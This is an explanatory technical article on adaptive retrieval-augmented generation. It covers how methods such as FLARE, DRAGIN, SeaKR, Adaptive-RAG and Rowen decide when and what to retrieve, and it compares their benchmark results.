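# Adaptive and self-critiquing retrieval: how language models decide when to search, what to search for and whether to trust the result

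## What goes wrong when a system retrieves for every question?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of text, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web, for passages relevant to a question. It adds them to the input of a language model, which then writes the answer. RAG is used because a model's own knowledge is limited. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, hold a great deal of factual knowledge, but that knowledge is fixed by training and goes out of date. It also has gaps, comes without references and is much harder to correct than a document, which an editor can fix in minutes.

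Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched once for every question, using the question itself as the query. This one-pass retrieval is still common. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it the right default for simple queries over a well-indexed collection. Adaptive retrieval methods instead decide case by case whether to search, when, and how much. Some also have the model criticise the passages it receives and the text it writes.

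### One question from start to finish

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, "Who was the director of The White Suit?" Without any retrieved passages, GPT-3 wrongly named Sachin Kundalkar. An answer that comes from the model's parameters alone is called a closed-book answer.

One-pass retrieval needs an index built in advance. Lewis and colleagues split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and ran every passage through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers). When a question comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The retriever scores each passage by the inner product of its vector and the question's (the sum of the products of matching entries) and returns the *k* highest-scoring passages, called the top-*k*.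 Retrievers that compare vectors are called "dense". A "sparse" retriever such as BM25 compares the words themselves, so it handles rare names well but paraphrase badly.

Mallen and colleagues used a dense retriever called Contriever and kept only the top passage. For a question about the film The White Suit, Contriever returned a paragraph about Lazar Ristovski, which mentions that he wrote, directed and produced the film and played the lead. Given that paragraph and the question, GPT-3 correctly answered "Lazar Ristovski".

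With several passages, the system needs a way to combine them. Lewis and colleagues weighted each passage by its retrieval probability and summed:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

where the sum runs over the top-*k* passages. They also trained the query encoder and the answering model together. Most later systems do neither. They paste the passages into the prompt and leave the model as it is, an approach that Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, showed to work with unmodified models.

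When asked "Who was the director of Black?" without retrieval, GPT-3 correctly answered Sanjay Leela Bhansali. Contriever then retrieved a passage about Noel Black, an American director whose surname matches the film's title, and with that passage in its input GPT-3 answered "Noel Black" instead.

### Rescue and harm

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) defines a rate for each of the two outcomes. The rescue rate is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong without retrieval and right with it. The harm rate is the share that it gets right without retrieval and wrong with it. The change in accuracy is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so a modest average gain can hide a high harm rate.

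It did for GPT-3. Mallen and colleagues sorted their questions by whether GPT-3 was right with and without Contriever's passage:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 24% | 10% (harm) |
| Wrong closed-book | 17% (rescue) | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34 to 41 percent. A system that left the passage out whenever it would turn a right answer wrong would have reached 51 percent. The passage contained a correct answer for 88 percent of the questions that retrieval changed from wrong to right, but for only 14 percent of those it changed from right to wrong, so most of these new errors came from failed searches. The most common failure in the examples is a passage about the wrong person or thing, as with Noel Black.

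The categories are a little less reliable than the percentages suggest. When asked what country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota, GPT-3 changed its answer from France to the United States after reading about a basketball player named Pierre, and the scoring counted that as a rescue. When asked who produced The Faculty, it named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez without retrieval but only Avellan with it. The scoring counted that as harm because the reference answer lists only Rodriguez.

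### How the experiments keep score

The exact match scoring rule gives credit only if the output equals a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. A looser rule, which Mallen and colleagues used, accepts any output that contains a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the output). If the reference is "Lazar Ristovski" and the output is "Ristovski", precision is 1, recall is ½ and F1 is ⅔, while exact match is zero.

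Longer texts need other measures. FactScore splits a text, typically a biography, into short single claims and reports the share that a reference source supports. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their cited passages combined, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Support here means that the passage is enough to establish the statement, so a supported statement can be false if the passage is false.

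Seven test sets recur in this literature.

| Test set | What it asks |
|---|---|
| PopQA | Short template questions about people, places and works, from famous to obscure |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with short answers |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Questions that need two linked facts, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions that need everyday knowledge and some reasoning, such as "Would a pear sink in water?" |
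| ASQA | Ambiguous questions whose answer should cover every reading: "where the Philadelphia Eagles play" may mean a city, a sports complex or a stadium |
| PubHealth | Claims about public health, to judge true or false |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice questions from science exams |

In *SELF-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT with and without retrieved passages on four of these sets, as a baseline for their method. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

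| Test set | ChatGPT, closed-book | ChatGPT, with retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (rare entities only) | 29.3 | 50.8 | +21.5 |
| TriviaQA | 74.3 | 65.7 | −8.6 |
| PubHealth | 70.1 | 54.7 | −15.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 75.3 | 75.3 | 0 |

The 1,399 PopQA questions were about entities whose Wikipedia pages drew fewer than 100 views a month. ChatGPT knew few of the answers, so retrieval could correct many and spoil few. On TriviaQA, it already answered three in four questions correctly without retrieval. The scores show only the net effect of answers corrected and answers spoiled, but retrieval must have made right answers wrong on at least 8.6 percent of TriviaQA questions and 15.4 percent of PubHealth questions. The unchanged score on ARC-Challenge may mean that the passages made no difference, or that retrieval corrected as many answers as it spoiled.

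How much a retrieved passage hurts depends on the model that reads it. On TriviaQA, the same kind of retrieval raised the score of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, from 54.5 to 64.1. PubHealth seems to be a different problem, because Alpaca 7B's score fell there too, from 49.8 to 40.2. Asai and colleagues observe that ordinary RAG helps little when the model can't copy the answer out of a passage, and it can't copy a verdict of true or false. StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions, fits that explanation. A GPT-3.5 model's score on it dropped from 72.9 to 68.6 after one retrieval (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*). These models are old, and newer ones store more knowledge in their parameters, but Dong and colleagues measured a similar fall on TriviaQA for Qwen3-32B, a recent open model.

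Besides the harm it can do, a single automatic search leaves the system unable to recover from a bad first query, as Tang and colleagues point out. Long answers also often require information that the question doesn't mention. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a summary about Joe Biden, where a search for his name may return nothing about his education or the date he announced his campaign, which the model needs only when it reaches those sentences. Retrieval also costs more, because OpenAI charges for the extra text the model reads. Mallen and colleagues paid $0.46 per thousand questions for closed-book answers and $3.08 with Contriever's passage attached.

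### Four decisions

The designer of a one-pass system makes all its decisions in advance, and they are the same for every question. Adaptive and self-critiquing methods let the system make four of these decisions separately for each question.

A system has to decide whether to retrieve at all and, in a longer text, when. GPT-3 should have skipped retrieval for Black but needed it for The White Suit. The system also has to decide what to search for, because the user's question may be a poor query. Once passages arrive, it has to decide whether to trust them and, after the model has written something, whether the passages support it.

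The last two checks catch different errors. Mallen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the occupation of Michael Shelley, a singer-songwriter. The retriever returned a passage about a mathematician of the same name, and GPT-3 answered that Michael Shelley is an American applied mathematician. The passage fully supports that answer, so only a check on whether the passage was about the right Michael Shelley would have caught the mistake.

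### Confidence as a sign of missing knowledge

For the decision whether to search, the most widely used evidence is the model's own confidence. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one. The probability of the chosen token is the token probability. For a whole answer of *n* tokens, Dong and colleagues use the average of the logarithms:

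confidence = (1/n) × Σ log p(token)

Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from looking doubtful merely because they are long.

A low probability suggests missing knowledge. If a model has firmly learned who directed a film, one name should get most of the probability. Otherwise, the probability spreads over many plausible names, and whichever one the model writes gets a small share. Jiang and colleagues rely on this idea and cite earlier findings that large models tend to be well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match their success rates. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent are right.

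A retrieval trigger (the signal and the threshold at which it starts a search) needs confidence scores that rank questions correctly, but the scores don't have to be calibrated. Suppose a model gives 90 percent confidence to answers that are right 70 percent of the time, and 60 percent to answers that are right 30 percent of the time. It is badly overconfident, yet a threshold at 75 percent still separates the better group from the worse. More generally, Dong and colleagues point out that any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves a tuned threshold's decisions unchanged.

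Even when a model's confidence ranks questions well, it can mislead a system about when to search. A model that knows a fact can look unsure because its probability is spread over several acceptable wordings. A model can also be confidently wrong, and then the system doesn't search. More fundamentally, confidence describes only the model, while the benefit of a search also depends on the retriever. About three quarters of the questions that GPT-3 got wrong closed-book stayed wrong with Contriever's passage, so even perfect detection of what the model didn't know would have triggered searches for all of them without correcting the answers.

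### Popularity, fixed intervals and sub-questions

Mallen and colleagues tried deciding when to retrieve without using the model's answer. They had built PopQA to test whether models remember famous things better than obscure ones, measuring fame by monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 clearly did. On the 4,000 least popular questions it scored 19 percent, compared with 16 percent for a smaller open model with 20 billion parameters, so scale helped little with obscure facts. Their rule was therefore to retrieve only if the subject's popularity was below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of question (such as directors, birthplaces or capitals) on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest.

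The best version, which combined Contriever with background passages that GPT-3 wrote, reached 46.5 percent, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. The rule also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. Small models gained little, because they could answer so few questions from memory that the thresholds sent almost every question to the retriever. The rule's main limitation is that it needs one named subject, a known type of question and a page-view count. PopQA supplies all three because its questions come from templates, but most questions that people ask do not.

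Other early work searched on a schedule, whether or not the model needed to. Ram and colleagues retrieved every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens of text as the query, and replaced the passage at the front of the input each time. Across their text collections, this improved text prediction as much as using a model two to three times larger. More frequent searching worked better but took more computation, because each new passage requires another search and reprocessing of the text that follows it. Better text prediction doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, though, and searching on a schedule can retrieve the wrong material because the query consists of what the model has just written, which may have little to do with what it is about to write.

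Decomposition deals with that weakness by having the model write its own sub-questions. For "Why did the founder of Versus die?" it would first ask who founded Versus, search, and then put the name it found into a second query. A single search with the original question could not reliably find the answer, because the question doesn't include the founder's name.

Jiang and colleagues reimplemented these approaches in a common setup and compared them on 2WikiMultihopQA with GPT-3.5. Exact match was 28.2 percent without retrieval and 39.4 with a single retrieval. Searching every 16 tokens gave 43.2, searching after every sentence gave 39.0, and decomposition gave 47.8. They used at most 500 questions, so gaps of a few points deserve little weight, but decomposition led a single retrieval by 8.4 points. However, decomposition required someone to write worked examples, including the sub-questions,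 for that particular kind of task.

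## How does forward-looking active retrieval decide when and what to search?

Decomposition works because the model writes out what information is needed next. Forward-looking active retrieval (FLARE), which Jiang and colleagues proposed in the same paper, guides the search in a similar way without hand-written sub-questions, by having the model draft the next sentence of its answer. If the draft contains a low-probability token, the system uses the draft to search, and the model then writes the sentence again with the new passages in its input. FLARE needs no training, so it can run on any model whose token probabilities are available.

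### The procedure

FLARE begins like one-pass retrieval. It searches with the user's question, and the model drafts its first sentence with those passages in its input. For each later sentence, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model drafts the sentence from the question and the answer so far, without any passages.
2. The system compares the probability of every token in the draft with a threshold, θ.
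3. If every token reaches θ, the system adds the draft to the answer and moves on.
4. If any token falls below θ, the system turns the draft into a query and the retriever returns passages.
5. The model writes the sentence again with those passages in front of the question, and the system adds this version to the answer.

In step 1 the model writes 64 tokens, which is longer than most sentences, and the system keeps only the first sentence. With each new search it also discards the earlier passages, so that the input doesn't outgrow the model's length limit. As a formula, the rule is:

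next sentence = draft, if p(token) ≥ θ for every token in the draft

next sentence = LM(passages, question, answer so far), otherwise

LM(…) is the text the language model writes when given those inputs. At θ = 0 a draft never triggers a search, and at θ = 1 every draft does.

FLARE decides whether to search based only on the least probable token in a sentence, while Dong and colleagues use an average over the whole answer. The difference matters when the fact depends on a single word. Suppose a sentence has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one, a surname, with a probability of 0.30. Its average log probability corresponds to a probability of 0.93 per token, which looks confident, but FLARE would still search because of the surname.

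The drawback is that longer sentences are more likely to trigger a search. If each token's probability had an independent 2 percent chance of falling below θ, a 20-token sentence would trigger a search 33 percent of the time and a 40-token sentence 55 percent.

FLARE decides when to search and what to search for, which are two of the four decisions a retrieval system has to make. It doesn't grade the passages it receives or check the rewritten sentence. If the retriever returns a page about the wrong person, as it did with Noel Black, nothing in the procedure stops the model from copying the mistake.

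### From an uncertain draft to a query

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", but he attended the University of Delaware. The probabilities below are invented to show how the method would treat this sentence.

| Token | Joe | Biden | attended | the | University | of | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (invented) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

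With θ at 0.8, "Pennsylvania" triggers a search. So would "attended" on its own, although there is nothing wrong with it.

The simplest query is the draft itself, but then the query includes the draft's error. A retriever that matches words will favour passages that mention Pennsylvania, and many of those also mention Biden because he was born there. Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to avoid this.

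One way to form the query is to mask uncertain words by removing every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β. Setting β to 0.4 removes "Pennsylvania" but keeps "attended", so the query is "Joe Biden attended the University of". A higher β removes more possible errors but leaves fewer words in the query.

The other is to ask a question about each uncertain span, meaning each run of tokens with probabilities below β. A second model, gpt-3.5-turbo, receives the user's question and the text so far, including the draft, and generates a question that the span answers. Here, that might be "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If the draft has several uncertain spans, the system searches once for each question and interleaves the results into a single ranked list.

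Either query could find a passage about Biden's education, and the model could then write "Delaware" instead. The correction also helps the rest of the answer, because the model drafts each later sentence from the text already written.

The two kinds of query performed about equally well. On ASQA with hints, where the prompt explains what is ambiguous about each question, masking scored 45.7 and generated questions scored 46.2. They tied on a summarisation test. Masking takes less computation because it doesn't need a second model. It also worked better than using the whole draft as the query. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match rose from 48.8 percent with nothing masked to 51.0 percent with β at 0.4, then fell slightly to 50.6 percent at 0.6.

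### Asking the model to write search commands

Jiang and colleagues also tried a more obvious approach, which they call FLARE-instruct. Its prompt tells the model to write a search command in square brackets whenever it needs information. In one worked example, about the colours of Ghana's flag, "Red is for" is followed by a command to search for "Ghana flag red meaning" and then by "the blood of martyrs". The prompt then shows examples of the actual task, such as answering two-step questions, and asks the model to use search commands while doing that task. When the model writes a command, the system pauses generation, runs the search and puts the retrieved passages at the front of the input.

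This version has no confidence threshold, because the model chooses when to search and writes the query. GPT-3.5 did neither well. It tended to write too few search commands, and when it wrote too many, they disrupted the answer. Jiang and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. They added 2.0 to the logit of the opening bracket, which multiplies its odds against any other token by about 7.4. After each search, they removed the command from the text and blocked the bracket for the next few tokens.

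Even with these adjustments, FLARE-instruct reached only 42.4 percent exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0 percent for the version that searches with drafts and 47.8 percent for decomposition. Decomposition uses examples tailored to the task, while the search examples in FLARE-instruct are generic. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to teach a model to write search queries through generic instructions and examples. They could use GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's API and could not train it to do better.

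### Results with GPT-3.5

The experiments used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on at most 500 examples from each test set. The retriever was BM25 over Wikipedia for every test set except WikiAsp, where the task is to summarize particular aspects of a subject, such as a school's academics and history. For WikiAsp, the system searched the open web through Bing and excluded Wikipedia and several sites that copy it, because the reference summaries came from Wikipedia. Jiang and colleagues used development data to choose the thresholds for each test set. θ was 0.4 for StrategyQA and 0.8 for the others, and β was always 0.4.

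The first four rows of the table show exact match, and the WikiAsp row shows UniEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency. "Fixed schedule" is the better of two results, one from searching every 16 tokens and the other from searching after every sentence.

| Test set | No retrieval | One-pass | Fixed schedule | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 39.4 | 43.2 | 51.0 |
| StrategyQA | 72.9 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
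| ASQA | 33.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| ASQA with hints | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| WikiAsp | 47.1 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

FLARE scored highest on every dataset, but its lead was large only on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it beat one-pass retrieval by 11.6 points. Its 3.2-point lead over decomposition on that dataset is less secure, because it amounts to 16 questions out of 500. On ASQA and WikiAsp, FLARE beat one-pass retrieval by only 1 to 3 points, even though it was combined with one-pass retrieval there. Jiang and colleagues suggest that answers to open-ended tasks are harder both to write and to score.

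StrategyQA is the smallest set, with 229 questions. The model answered ten fewer correctly with one-pass retrieval than with no retrieval, and ten more with FLARE. This fits the idea that a system should not retrieve when the model is confident, but a difference of ten questions is weak evidence.

### Better queries or better timing?

FLARE differs from a fixed schedule in both when it searches and what it searches for, so its overall score can't show which change helped. To test the query separately, Jiang and colleagues compared two systems that searched at every sentence, one using the previous sentence as its query and the other using a draft of the next sentence. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match was 39.0 percent with the previous sentence and 48.8 percent with the draft. On ASQA with hints, it rose from 42.5 to 45.9 percent.

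The question about the founder of Versus shows why. The target answer first names the founder, Gianni Versace, and then describes how he was killed. When the model is about to write the second sentence, a query made from the first will search for information about who founded Versus, which is no longer needed. A draft of the second sentence is already about Versace's death, even if some of its details are wrong. Including more of the earlier text in the query doesn't help either. In a related test, exact match was 43.6 percent with the last 32 tokens as the query and 39.0 percent with everything the model had written so far.

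Most of FLARE's advantage on 2WikiMultihopQA comes from searching with the next sentence instead of the previous one. That change accounts for 9.8 of the 12 points that the complete method gained over searching with the previous sentence. Masking and selective timing together account for the other 2.2 points. Masking may explain all of them, because FLARE with nothing masked scored 48.8 percent, the same as searching at every sentence.

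Jiang and colleagues varied θ from 0 to 1 and recorded how exact match changed with the share of sentences that triggered a search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score levelled off once the system searched for more than 60 percent of sentences, so skipping the remaining searches had little effect on accuracy. On StrategyQA, the score fell once the share passed 50 percent. Across their test sets, searching for 40 to 80 percent of sentences usually worked well.

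These curves show that searching less often can work as well or better, but not that token probabilities pick the right sentences to search for. Showing that would require FLARE to beat a budget-matched baseline, a policy that reads as many passages on average but decides when to search without using the question or the draft, such as by choosing sentences at random. Jiang and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

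### Does the draft help when the model doesn't know the answer?

Searching with a draft seems to require some knowledge of the answer, even though the search is meant to supply missing knowledge. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, using HyDE and Query2doc, two earlier methods related to FLARE. Both have a model write an imaginary passage that answers a question or checks a claim, and then use that passage in the search. They were tested with seven language models on three sets of claims to verify, and both improved retrieval on all three sets.

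They then separated the claims by whether the model's imaginary passage already contained a sentence that followed from the real evidence. On FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, the ordinary retriever found 26.8 percent of the evidence in its top five results. HyDE with GPT-4o-mini found 37.3 percent overall, 40.0 percent for claims with such a sentence and only 23.4 percent for those without one. Claims with such a sentence made up 83.5 percent of the total, so the average gain came from cases in which the model could already reproduce some of the evidence.

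The comparison is not quite fair to HyDE, because the 26.8 percent covers all claims and those in the second group may be harder to find evidence for. FLARE should also have an advantage over HyDE, since it drafts one sentence instead of a passage and can remove the doubtful words. Even so, the result is a reason to expect less from FLARE on obscure or very recent facts. A model that has learned that Biden went to university, but not which one, can still write a useful query. If it has learned nothing about the person, its draft may be about the wrong things altogether, and masking would leave little to search with.

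### Results on other models

Later comparisons were much less favourable to FLARE. In *DRAGIN*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2024) reimplemented it on three open chat models, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Vicuna with 13 billion, and ran each on four test sets. FLARE scored below one-pass retrieval in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set, and was practically level in the other. In nine, it did worse than the same model without retrieval. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where FLARE had done best with GPT-3.5, the larger Llama 2 scored 22.4 percent with FLARE and 24.5 percent with one-pass retrieval.

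Su and colleagues also tested timing and query separately. To test timing, they always used the last complete sentence as the query and changed only the rule that triggered a search. On IIRC, a set of questions whose accompanying text omits some of the information needed, the larger Llama 2 scored 12.8 percent with FLARE's trigger, 15.5 percent when searching at fixed token intervals, and 17.1 percent when searching after every sentence. FLARE's trigger also scored lowest with Vicuna, but by less than a point.

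To test the query, Su and colleagues kept the timing fixed and changed only the search text, using HotpotQA, another set of questions that need two linked facts. With the larger Llama 2, FLARE's masked sentence scored 26.2 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for the preceding sentence and 24.1 percent for the last 25 tokens. This supports Jiang and colleagues' view that the query is the stronger part of FLARE, but the advantage is far smaller than the 9.8 points they reported. Su and colleagues concluded that FLARE's timing was "far from perfect".

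They were presenting a competing method, whose trigger also weighs how much later words depend on an uncertain token, so their version of FLARE may not be the strongest possible. A poorly suited threshold may also have hurt FLARE's results. On IIRC, it searched 5.5 times per question with the larger Llama 2 but only 0.3 times with Vicuna. Token probabilities evidently behave very differently across models, so a threshold that works for one may be useless for another. The calibration findings behind FLARE also concerned large models and may hold less well for small ones.

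*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared FLARE with retrieving once for every question, using a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are the percentages of answers that contain the reference answer, on 500 questions from each dataset. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries, SQuAD of questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs, and MuSiQue of questions that need several linked facts.

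| Test set | One-pass | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37.4 | 42.4 |
| Natural Questions | 49.6 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | 31.2 | 23.8 |
| HotpotQA | 41.0 | 37.2 |
| MuSiQue | 10.0 | 9.0 |

FLARE did better on two datasets and worse on four. Its gain on 2WikiMultihopQA was about half as large as in the original result. A method that searched after each reasoning step, using the latest sentence as its query, reached 45.4 percent on the same dataset, so in this test the gain required neither the forward-looking query nor the selective timing.

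Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well FLARE's uncertainty scores identified questions the model could not answer from memory. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen question it gets right. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1. FLARE's AUC ranged from 0.51 on MuSiQue to 0.62 on 2WikiMultihopQA. With a signal this weak, the system will often search unnecessarily and fail to search when it should.

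### Limits of the method

Jiang and colleagues report that FLARE gave no significant gain on two test sets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Wizard of Wikipedia contains conversations with replies of about 20 tokens on average, so there is little reason to search several times. ELI5 asks for long answers to open-ended questions. One-pass retrieval didn't help there either, which they attribute to known problems with scoring such answers and with getting models to base them on the retrieved passages.

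FLARE also makes the model do more work. If half the drafts for a ten-sentence answer trigger a search, the model writes ten drafts and five replacements, whereas with one-pass retrieval it writes the answer once. If the system uses generated questions, it also calls the second model for every uncertain span. After each search, the model must reprocess the text that follows the new passages, as it does when searches run on a fixed schedule. In tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, FLARE called the language model between 2.1 and 5.1 times per question, depending on the test set.

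A more practical obstacle is that some companies no longer reveal token probabilities. In 2023 OpenAI's interface supplied them for text-davinci-003. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message to expect from GPT-5 series models, according to which token probabilities are not supported "with reasoning models". Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026), which compares retrieval methods for such models, includes FLARE only "where probabilities are available". Anyone who runs an open model can still read the probabilities directly.

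Better access wouldn't help with errors the model makes with high confidence. If the model in the Biden example had given "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.93 and "attended" a probability above the threshold θ, no token would have triggered a search, and the wrong university would have stayed in the answer. Raising θ would catch more of these errors, but it would also bring the system closer to searching for every sentence. FLARE can't detect omissions either, because it checks only the sentences that the model drafts. If a summary of Biden's life never mentions his education, there are no tokens about it to fall below the threshold, so the system never searches for it.

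## Which other signals can show that a model needs to retrieve?

FLARE uses token probabilities to estimate whether a model lacks knowledge. Other methods use the wording of the question, the model's attention and internal states, the agreement among several answers, or the first few words of a draft.

### Sorting questions by complexity

In *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024), a small language model reads the question before the main model writes anything and assigns it to one of three classes. The main model answers class A questions without retrieval and class B questions after a single retrieval. For class C questions, it reasons one step at a time while the system searches repeatedly. "Paris is the capital of what?" belongs in class A. A question about when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region around Philipsburg belongs in class C because it takes four reasoning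 steps. The class determines whether and how the system retrieves, so the method has no threshold to tune.

Nobody had labelled questions in this way, so Jeong and colleagues generated the labels. They ran all three routes on 400 questions from each of six datasets and labelled each question with the simplest route that answered it correctly. If every route failed, they labelled the question by its dataset: B if that dataset's questions need one fact, C if they need several. The classifier has 770 million parameters, but a version with 60 million did almost as well.

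With GPT-3.5, 49.0 percent of the system's answers contained the reference answer, compared with 45.3 percent for one-pass retrieval and 49.7 percent for repeated retrieval on every question. The system used 1.03 retrieval steps per question, while repeated retrieval used 2.81. A perfect classifier would have reached 58.6 percent with 0.50 steps per question.

Much of that gap probably comes from class A. In a test with FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller open model, the classifier recognised only 31 percent of the questions that needed no retrieval, sending 47 percent to a single retrieval and 22 percent to repeated retrieval. It was right about two thirds of the time for each of the other classes. This is unsurprising, since the wording of a question often shows how many steps it takes but gives little indication of what a particular model has memorised. A wrong route is also hard to notice afterwards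 because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it just produces a weaker answer, and finding the mistake would require running the route that the system didn't take.

### Weighting uncertainty by attention

In the Biden example, FLARE would search because of the word "attended", although nothing was wrong with it. DRAGIN, the competing method from Su and colleagues, tries to ignore doubtful words that don't matter. It gives each token a score:

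score = entropy × attention × word filter

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the tokens it could have written at that point. It is −Σ p log p, summed over those tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and log *n* if *n* tokens are equally likely. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much the model draws on one token while processing another. The attention term is the largest weight that any later token places on this one in the model's last layer. The word filter is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for everything else. The system searches if any token's score exceeds a threshold θ.

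Suppose "attended" has an entropy of 0.9 and a maximum attention weight of 0.2, while "Pennsylvania" has 1.6 and 0.6 (invented numbers). Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.18 and 0.96, so with the threshold θ at 0.6, only "Pennsylvania" triggers a search. Because the attention weight comes from later tokens, the model has to write past a word before the system can score it. When a token triggers a search, the system cuts the text back to that token, retrieves three passages and has the model continue from there.

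DRAGIN also uses attention to build the query. It selects the earlier tokens with the highest attention weights from the token the model was uncertain about, and puts them in their original order. The query can therefore include a name from several sentences back, even if the current sentence contains only "he".

With the larger Llama 2, DRAGIN scored 30.4 percent exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 24.5 for one-pass retrieval and 27.0 for searching after every sentence. On IIRC it scored 18.5, slightly below one-pass retrieval at 19.6. When Su and colleagues held the query fixed on IIRC, DRAGIN's timing beat searching after every sentence by 1.6 points with Llama 2 and 9.3 with Vicuna. When they held the timing fixed on HotpotQA, DRAGIN's query beat FLARE's by 5.2 points with Llama 2.

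DRAGIN's trigger was not always selective. On StrategyQA with the larger Llama 2, it searched 4.8 times per question, compared with 4.9 for searching after every sentence. The trigger was at least stable on HotpotQA, where exact match stayed between 29.3 and 30.4 percent as the threshold θ went from 0.3 to 1.0.

### Reading uncertainty from internal states

Token probabilities and entropy describe the model's output. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses the vectors that the model computes while producing that output. The model generates 20 continuations of the same input, with some randomness. *SeaKR* then takes the middle-layer vector at each continuation's end-of-text token, because that vector draws on everything before it. If the model knows the answer, the 20 vectors should be similar.

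To measure how alike the vectors are, SeaKR computes the inner product of every pair, arranges the results in a square table called a Gram matrix, and uses the determinant of a regularised version as its score. For two vectors of length 1, the determinant without regularisation is 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.02 when they are nearly parallel, with *c* at 0.99, and 0.75 when *c* is 0.5. SeaKR searches if the score exceeds a threshold δ. Yao and colleagues argue that internal states are less sensitive to wording, so two phrasings of one answer shouldn't look like uncertainty.

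SeaKR uses the same score for two later choices. It retrieves three passages and keeps the one that leaves the model least uncertain, and at the end it picks the less uncertain of two ways of composing the answer. With the smaller Llama 2, it reached an F1 of 36.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 39.7 on HotpotQA, compared with 30.0 and 34.2 for DRAGIN. On TriviaQA and IIRC it led by less than a point. Yao and colleagues found that the choices about using passages improved results more than the decision about when to retrieve, so these F1 figures only partly support using uncertainty to trigger retrieval. Picking the passage that makes the model most certain is also risky, because that passage can lead it to a wrong answer. The paragraph about Noel Black, for example, may have made GPT-3 quite certain of the wrong director.

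### Checking whether answers agree

A simpler way to detect uncertainty is to ask the question again and compare the answers. *Rowen* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has the model answer rephrased versions of a question in English and Chinese, and searches if the answers conflict by more than a threshold. A second version compares the model's answers with those of a different model, and a hybrid adds the two inconsistency scores. On StrategyQA, the hybrid reached 75.6 percent accuracy, compared with 68.5 for Adaptive-RAG and 62.5 for the rule based on popularity.

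Rowen uses only the text of the answers, so it works with models whose token probabilities aren't available. Comparing two models' answers can also expose an error that one model makes every time, as long as the other doesn't make it too. However, the method requires many model calls.

Agreement and entropy can point in opposite directions for the same question. Take "Who was the director of Black?", which GPT-3 answered correctly without retrieval, and suppose that a model could start its answer in four ways:

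| First token | Probability (invented) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sanjay | 0.40 | Sanjay Leela Bhansali |
| The | 0.35 | The director was Sanjay Leela Bhansali |
| It | 0.15 | It was Sanjay Leela Bhansali |
| Black | 0.10 | Black was directed by Sanjay Leela Bhansali |

The entropy of the first token is 1.25, so a system that searches whenever any token's entropy exceeds 1.0 would search, and might retrieve the passage about Noel Black. Five sampled answers would all name Bhansali, so a system that measures disagreement between answers would keep the right answer without searching. Entropy is misleading here because the model is unsure only about how to phrase the answer.

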